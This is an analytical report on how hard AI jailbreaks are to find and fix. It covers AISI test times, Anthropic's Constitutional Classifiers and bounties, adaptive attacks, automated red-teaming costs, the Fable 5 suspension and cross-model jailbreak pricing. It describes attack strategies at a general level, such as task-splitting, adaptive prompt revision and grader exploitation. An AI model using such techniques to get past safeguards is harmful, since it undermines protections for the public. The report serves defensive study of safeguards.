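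The proofs depend on assumptions that a developer can partly avoid. The cryptographic result shows only that no efficient filter works for some models. It also requires the model to solve the puzzle and comply with the hidden request, but a model with good refusal training may read the request and decline. The arguments from codes and puzzles assume that the filter has to let through harmless text it can't read. A company could block any text its filter can't read, and most customers would hardly notice. Splitting a task into harmless questions is harder to prevent, though account reviews may catch it.

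An incomplete filter can still be useful if it makes attacks difficult enough. In the earlier example, the patch cut a variant's success rate from 50% to 3.2%, which raised the average number of failures before a success from one to about 30. If one failure in five leads to an account ban, the attacker loses about six accounts for each success, up from one for every five successes. Someone acting on impulse will probably give up, and anyone who persists is easier to notice.

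The extra work of finding a jailbreak deters people less when one search can serve many of them. Someone who finds a reliable jailbreak can use it until the next patch without searching again. A seller like the Russian-speaking hacker Trim can search once and sell the result to all his customers.

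## Are the best-defended models becoming harder to break?

On some dangerous topics, expert testers now need hours to find a jailbreak where they once needed minutes. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, for universal jailbreaks that would make them help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, including these two.

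The comparison is too limited to show that every jailbreak has become 40 times as hard to find, partly because of what the hours measure. If every jailbreak had, p in the formula N = A × p × T would have fallen to a fortieth of its old value, more than offsetting the twelvefold growth in ChatGPT's audience since 2023.

### What an expert hour measures

For the earlier model, the tester used an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the work of discovering it. For the later model, the tester had to develop a new attack. If someone published the new attack, the next person might also need only 10 minutes, at least until the developer patched it.

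The figure also depends on who is searching for the jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". His team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved, so seven hours of its work today may represent more protection than seven hours did a year earlier. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, but nobody seems to have measured how much longer. The institute also counted how often the two models complied, which doesn't show whether their answers were correct or usable by a novice.

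Luck matters too. Suppose a tester has the same small chance of success in every minute of searching, so that search times follow an exponential distribution. If two models are equally hard to break, the chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is

2 / (1 + r)

For r = 40, this is about 5%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But one search per model gives only a very imprecise estimate of the size of the difference. On the same assumption, a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from barely above 1 to almost 1,600.

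Even an exact ratio for two models would not establish a trend. The institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on the systems and topics compared.

### Later results on cyberattacks

The institute has since tested whether two OpenAI models would help with cyberattacks. In spring 2026, its experts developed a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

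The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better against the institute. In the model's system card, which describes its risks and tests, OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

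The testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the AI system that judged their requests, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Criminals don't get this help, so an outsider would probably need longer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. The same model can therefore look strong or weak depending on the tester's access, time and budget.

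OpenAI's own figures suggest that its defences were weaker against cyber requests than biological ones. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological ones and 80.6% of the cyber ones. If attackers' requests resembled these examples, a cyber request would be almost four times as likely to get through as a biological one.

The institute's jailbreak times were, in order, 10 minutes, 7 hours, 6 hours and "within hours". They are also unreliable evidence of a single jump followed by a plateau, because the later tests covered a different topic and the testers had more experience and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, unusual access. But if the effort required had kept growing 40-fold every six months across all topics, jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken at least hundreds of hours.

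### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of one defence, its Constitutional Classifiers. The written constitution for chemical weapons allows explaining household chemicals but forbids helping people acquire restricted ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how a language model without refusal training writes harmful and harmless requests, with answers, for each category. The researchers then have the examples translated, reworded and recast in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks.

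The original system had both an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token Claude wrote, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and it could stop Claude mid-sentence. This let users read the answer as Claude wrote it instead of waiting for a check at the end.

These classifiers accounted for most of the protection. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming programme, a model without refusal training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure was low probably because many participants had changed the questions to get past the classifiers, which made the answers less harmful.

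### Invited experts, then the public

In the invited bounty, about 183 active participants spent two months trying to find one technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total, because partial successes also earned money. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

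None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best reports had exploited the automatic grader more than the classifiers. Some participants, for example, scored points by obtaining very long answers. One report appeared to succeed on all ten questions, but the researchers traced this to a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

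This was the prototype that refused almost half of Claude's traffic. The test therefore showed that a very strict system could resist skilled people for two months, but left open whether a usable one could.

Partial protection may still stop a project that needs many correct answers. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Suppose an attacker has the same 60% chance at each step of a ten-step process and needs every answer. The chance of completing it is

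0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

*Constitutional Classifiers* contains a similar calculation, which also allows for partial answers and likewise treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. A real attacker could try again or find a missing step in a textbook, so the protection is probably weaker than calculated.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and invited anyone to break it. Anthropic later reported that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. All 339 got an answer to the first question, which suggests the count leaves out anyone who failed to.

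Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious users and patch the weaknesses they found. But real attackers don't have to stop after seven days. If the public spent 1,000 hours a week attacking a similar system, and found a universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours, it would find about 14 a year. That estimate is based on a single success, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

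### A cheaper successor

Further testing revealed a weakness in checking requests and answers separately. Some jailbreaks made Claude's answer look harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question, but they also made Claude less capable. On a difficult science exam where guessing would score about 25%, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 49% under one such attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about this difference because it suggests that someone could design an attack that weakens Claude's answers even less.

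Researchers built a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It resisted attacks better than the previous pair of classifiers but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the amount of computing, they had a smaller classifier screen all traffic first and pass on only suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which reuses the activations that Claude has already computed for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

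score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores:

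final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either check alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

| Version of the classifiers | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Reads each answer together with the request | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% |
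| Two-stage version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original. It also advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% it reported in early 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the previous generation in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two-stage version it improves on. The saving in computing is much more impressive, and it makes the safeguard far easier for a company to justify using on all its traffic.

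Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. They had found four universal jailbreaks for the previous generation, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the version that reads both sides of the conversation, after 100 hours.

One participant took 30 hours to find the single vulnerability in the final system, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. Either number could be reported as the time needed to break the system. The institute's 7 hours describe one successful search, so they are more like the 30 hours and shouldn't be compared with the total, which includes the time of everyone who failed.

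The test was too small to show that the final version is safer than the two-stage one. Even at the two-stage version's rate of one vulnerability per 114,000 attempts, testers making 198,000 attempts would find one or none about half the time. Combining the results for the three newer versions gives better evidence. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. That is less than half the rate, and chance alone would produce a drop this large only about one time in 20. The models, questions and payments also changed between tests, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Outside experts' success against the two-stage version also showed that paid testers can miss a universal jailbreak.

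### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Anthropic also tested its original classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts worked on Claude, compared with 4.4% with them. Such a test is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't simulate a real attacker, who studies the defence and tries something else when a prompt fails.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

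| Type of defence | Example | Fixed test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | – | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The examples in the table all defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Two of the 12 defences focus mainly on jailbreaks, and they did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one and 100% against the other.

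Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break these defences, not how much effort it would take. They allowed the attacker a lot of computing power and, when testing filters, let the attack program see the filter's confidence scores. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop most people. The researchers call filters limited but useful, because they block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add.

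Nasr and colleagues didn't test Constitutional Classifiers, which use much larger models than most of the filters in their study. Anthropic's human tests are also closer to what they recommend, because the bounty's participants knew how the system worked and could revise their attacks. Those tests deserve more weight than the 4.4% result from the 10,000 prompts, even though some of the prompts were designed to fool classifiers. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol deserve more weight for the same reason, although they are less favorable.

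### Do more capable models resist better by themselves?

A model that is better at recognising what a user wants might be harder to trick. Davies recalls that people in the field once hoped models would eventually become smart enough to refuse harmful requests without extra protection.

The institute looked for this effect in data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. It compared each model's score on a difficult science exam with how often attacks on the model succeeded. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but exam scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Predictions of a model's resistance based on its exam score would therefore often be badly wrong.

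Even this weak link may have another cause. Companies that can afford to train the most capable models can also spend more on safeguards, which would produce some correlation even if capability gave no protection. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary a model's capability while keeping its safety training the same. The institute's conclusion that resistance depends mainly on effort and investment seems right, and it fits Anthropic's finding that refusal training did much less than the classifiers.

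OpenAI's figures for recent models point the same way. They cover the models' own answers to biology requests, without the monitoring system.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable of the four, but it handled severe requests slightly less safely than the two models before it. It was much better at answering harmless requests, which OpenAI had worked on during training. OpenAI probably accepted slightly weaker refusals from the model because other safeguards would catch some of the failures.

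A more capable model helps more when a company uses it as the classifier. Anthropic trained classifiers from five sizes of Claude model on the same data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate. But a larger classifier costs more to run on every request, so a company may protect a very capable model with a much weaker classifier, which makes disguised requests harder to catch.

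### Does AI-run red-teaming favour attackers or defenders?

Developers now use AI to search for jailbreaks before attackers do. To look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single A100, a common AI processor.

OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best jailbreak it had found. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's performance. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

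That 0% applies to one attack, and the institute's testers found other universal jailbreaks in the same model, often within hours. Nasr and colleagues also found that people still outperformed automated attacks. On a selection of defences and scenarios, human red-teamers succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the humans, because more than 500 people took part in the competition and one person's success was enough to count. It still shows that developers who rely only on automated testing will miss attacks that people can find.

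Attackers can automate too. In February 2026, the institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and of GPT-5's input classifier for about $210. The OpenAI test used accounts exempt from bans, and neither figure includes the months of research behind the attack. Once that research is done, though, each further attack can cost little.

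Automation makes it easier to search for attacks, which can help developers as well as attackers. A developer has to defend against every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works, but the developer can search before release, when there is nobody to harm, and with information that outsiders lack. It can also train its safeguards on each successful attack, and automation makes it practical to keep generating new attacks against the model throughout training. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, this approach helped, at least against attacks of the kind used in training, whereas training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection.

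Large automated searches are also easy to notice. If a search takes 500,000 requests, a classifier flags half of them, and the company bans an account after 50 flags, the attacker would need 5,000 accounts. Those could easily cost more than the computing. Someone who finds a jailbreak by hand in a few hours may trigger too few flags to be banned.

Whether automation helps the attacker or the developer therefore depends a good deal on how well the developer monitors its accounts. A classifier that checks each conversation separately can't detect that thousands of failed attempts belong to the same search. The developer has to connect them, which is harder when they arrive through another firm's product and it isn't clear which of that firm's customers sent them. OpenAI lets such firms attach an identifier for each user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the firm's other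 customers.

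## What happened when a jailbreak was reported within days of a launch?

Developers rarely publish how long they take to repair a jailbreak. The main dates are public for one jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because the US government intervened three days after its launch and Anthropic took the model offline.

### From launch to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so Fable 5's safeguards were very important. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break them. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's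 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

Researchers at Amazon found a narrower jailbreak, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

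Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that greeted the model about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59pm, a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

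More than two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. After Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

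### What the technique obtained

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it called minor and previously known. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to review a program's code and fix any flaws. Programmers ask for this kind of help every day.

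Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. On this evidence, jailbreaking Fable 5 would have given an attacker nothing they couldn't get from an ordinary account with another chatbot.

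The comparison has two weaknesses besides Anthropic's interest in the result. A model can find a flaw much more easily when it has been pointed to the right part of the code, and Anthropic doesn't say in its account how much help the weaker models got. The tests also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. If someone used the same technique on a harder program, Fable 5 might find flaws that weaker models would miss. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to its Mythos models, but the published comparison doesn't establish that for other programs.

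The exploit code also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's description of the findings as routine defensive work. Anthropic's later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards lists exploit development as a high-risk use that the classifiers should block. But defenders write such code to prove that a flaw is real, so the same code can be defensive or high-risk depending on who wants it.

### Did the government overreact?

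Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic. The company said that the directive cited national security without giving details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives an argument that officials could have made. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly. If Fable 5's safeguards were easy to bypass, the public would have had access to much the same model, and governments do intervene over risks of that size from other technologies. But the Amazon report showed only that one borderline kind of request got through, which falls far short of showing that the safeguards were easy to bypass.

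Anthropic replied that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. That is hard to dispute, since the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious, in every model it had tested that was released up to October 2025. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

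Outside commentators disagreed about who was at fault. Willison called the order "nuts". *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a Substack essay, is more sympathetic to officials because they had urgent information from a company with more reason to favour Anthropic than to harm it. It notes that the ban lasted less than three weeks, and puts more blame on Amazon's security team for taking such a weak example to the White House. *Fable's Return and Fallout* questions whether governments should intervene in releases and argues that, if they do, companies need to know the standards in advance. The newsletter that published it discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

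Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the original and the new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department suspended a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. Outsiders can't easily check this, because administration officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

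Suspending the model for everyone looks excessive given what the technique is known to have produced. But officials may not have had the comparison with weaker models on 12 June, and they couldn't be sure that a narrow jailbreak wouldn't lead to a broader one. They could still have asked Anthropic to block that kind of code review, much as the eventual repair did, and left the rest of the model available while the company investigated.

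### The safety margin

Fable 5 had refused this sort of code review because of its safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. The margin was much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and requests become truly dangerous at 70. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 upwards, a jailbreak that makes requests look even slightly safer will let something dangerous through. If it blocks from 40 upwards, the margin is 30 points. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 then lets through requests with a true score of up to 60, all of them harmless. It exposes something dangerous only if

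reduction in apparent danger > size of the margin

These numbers are invented, and a real classifier's scores are less tidy. In the example, the protection also means that everyone whose harmless request scores between 40 and 70 gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

Anthropic was most restrictive in biology, blocking almost all queries when it launched Fable 5. It says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. A wide safety margin can therefore get a model to the public sooner, but it makes the model less useful to people in the blocked field.

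The margin also makes minor jailbreaks more common, because blocking more harmless requests gives people more chances to get past a block without obtaining anything dangerous. If Anthropic had allowed Fable 5 to find simple flaws from the start, most of the Amazon report would have described normal use of the product. Officials who hear only that someone bypassed the safeguards may mistake a breach of the margin for something much worse.

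A margin gives less protection against an attacker who splits a dangerous task into harmless pieces. Each piece scores low because it is harmless on its own, so a wider margin stops the attack only if it blocks those pieces and similar requests from everyone else.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company adds that the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

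If 1% of attempts succeeded, 69 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success, though this hardly matters for a request as harmless as this one.

The figure also covers only the technique in the report. In the *Rapid Response* experiments, a retrained classifier stopped familiar attacks more reliably than new variants. Anthropic didn't publish a figure for variants, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier blocked a family of jailbreaks or little more than one prompt. It was trained to target the behaviour as well as the wording, which is a reason to expect it to stop some rewordings too.

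Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. Within days of the model's return, users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic biology questions. The extra blocks affected paying customers doing ordinary work, even though the technique they were meant to stop had given attackers little or nothing.

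Two months later, Anthropic allowed much of what it had blocked. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, all users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Users may also obtain inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not a working exploit. The change supports Anthropic's claim that the Amazon technique posed little danger. It also suggests that the June repair did more to end the suspension than to protect anyone.

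### How fast was the response?

Anthropic withdrew the model within five hours of receiving the order, but the controls did not end until 18 days after the order. That period included negotiations and government testing, so the engineering alone may have taken much less time.

The public could use the technique for about three days, from the launch until the suspension. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 online during the repair, the public could have used it for about three weeks. In the formula N = A × p × T, withdrawing a model shortens T for every jailbreak of it, including unreported ones. But it also takes the model away from people who weren't jailbreaking it, and the unreported jailbreaks may work again when the model returns.

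Reducing the false positives took longer than blocking the technique. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. A developer under pressure can widen a block quickly, then spend months working out which harmless requests to allow again.

These dates are weak evidence of how long an ordinary repair takes. Amazon is a large company and a partner of Anthropic, and its report had the US government's backing. An unknown researcher's report might wait much longer for attention. The model was also offline, so attackers couldn't test the new classifier and adapt while engineers were working on it. The case provides no evidence about jailbreaks whose finders kept them secret.

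Anthropic has made some changes that could speed up later responses. It keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days so staff can study jailbreaks after they happen, and it has opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. It is also creating a team to watch the main channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to devastate a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity.

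### Scoring a jailbreak

Developers and governments need some agreement on how bad a jailbreak is so they can decide how urgently to respond. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have drafted a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level.

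The table shows how the criteria apply to two invented jailbreaks. In the minor case, someone posts a prompt that gets a model to point out a well-known flaw in one blogging program. In the severe case, the prompt gets a model to find unknown flaws in many kinds of software and write working attacks on them.

| Criterion | Question | Minor case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero: free scanners find the same flaw | Maximum: it greatly speeds up even experts |
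| Breadth | How many different attacks does it help with? | Zero: it works on one flaw | Maximum: it works on most software |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI does an attack take? | High: one prompt, first try | Maximum: one prompt, first try, and the model does the rest |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Maximum: it is public | Maximum: it is public |
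| Level | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The minor case scores well on two criteria, but it is still rated CJS-0 because assessors stop as soon as they find no capability gain. The Amazon technique would also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A shared scale might therefore have helped in June, but officials would still have had to trust the developer's tests or run their own.

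Capability gain depends on expertise in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponisation depends on skill with language models. A jailbreak could produce attacks that impress professional hackers but take weeks of careful prompting to get. If only some of its results work, and an expert has to pick them out, the capability gain is lower.

Adding the scores can understate some dangers. For example, a jailbreak that a spy agency spent months developing and kept secret would score zero for discoverability, even though a capable attacker already has it. To account for such cases, assessors can raise the final level, but they can never lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include that developers can't fix the jailbreak soon, or that it becomes worse when combined with another.

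Scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond other available models creates a different problem. If three companies' models all helped with the same serious attack, a jailbreak of any one could score low because the attacker could use another. Each company could then treat fixing its own model as unimportant, while the overall danger remained high.

### Fable since the suspension

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (15 June 2026) used automated attacks to try to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three AI judges checked each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and simple disguises almost never worked. Most successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise the prompt after each failure. This fits the earlier finding by Nasr and colleagues that tests with fixed prompts make defences look stronger than they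 are.

On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September, it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. The September statement rules out less, because Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is not only universal but also easy to find and use. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop might not count as critical.

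Trajectory Labs, one of three outside firms that tested Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaches. In ten of these, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of the ten led to a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1's help, though this is an expectation, not a test result.

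Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could have legitimate uses. It got useful information on two of the legitimate-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Because the test included only 100 harmful questions, the true success rate on similar ones could still be as high as 3%. With over 6,700 prompts, 10a Labs obtained nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon.

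Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is possible if the classifiers have become better at recognising harmless work. But a smaller safety margin would also reduce blocks, and would leave less room for error when somebody finds a jailbreak.

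The underlying model has also become more useful to anyone who gets past the safeguards. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, a difference of about 150 flaws. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. A jailbreak that gave the public access to those abilities would have to score above zero for capability gain, whereas the Amazon technique probably would have scored zero.

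## Does the protection reach every widely used model?

If Claude refuses a request, the user can put it to another chatbot a minute later. Former Boko Haram members described using models from at least four companies. Strong safeguards on one model therefore stop a determined attacker only if the other models that could help are well defended too.

### The cheapest suitable model

Suppose n models are good enough for an attacker's purpose, and finding a working jailbreak for them costs c₁, c₂ and so on. An attacker who knows these costs and can switch freely pays only the lowest:

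cost = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

If four models cost $50, $300, $14,000 and $14,000 to break, the attacker pays $50. Making the fourth model ten times as hard to break changes nothing for this attacker. If the first company raises the cost of breaking its model to $14,000, the attacker pays $300 to break the second.

Real attackers don't know in advance how hard each model is to break, so they have to try several. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the outcome as depending on whether an attacker first finds a weak model, settles for something less harmful, or attracts the attention of security staff. Spreading the attempts over several companies helps the attacker avoid detection, because each company sees only a few of them.

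The attacker also needs a model that is capable enough. Many models can explain how a well-known piece of malware works, but very few can find new flaws in carefully tested software. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 therefore matter most for abilities that competing models lack, and do much less to prevent crimes that any recent chatbot could help with.

### One set of jailbreaks, four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the cost of a jailbreak varies. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Adam Gleave runs, tested the same jailbreaks on the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026.

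The researchers started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others disguise the request, add pressure or follow up on the answer. The blocks combine in more than 100 million ways, so they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

The 360 harmful requests covered five topics, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with little or no legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these questions. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a topic, or 54 of the 72.

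Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. In each topic, a combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on 12 of 24 others, and finally on 54 of the full 72. The first round needs only eight requests per combination and discards few good jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests passes it about 97% of the time, compared with about 6% for one that works on 20%.

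| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model or topic. The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500.

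### What does $58 buy?

The $58 is an average. The researchers divided what they spent on a model in the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, so they must have spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In FAR.AI's full results, a jailbreak of Grok that was universal in at least one topic cost $58 on average. This is narrower than the claim in FAR.AI's announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every topic. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

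An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten slight variations on it are worth little more than the original. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

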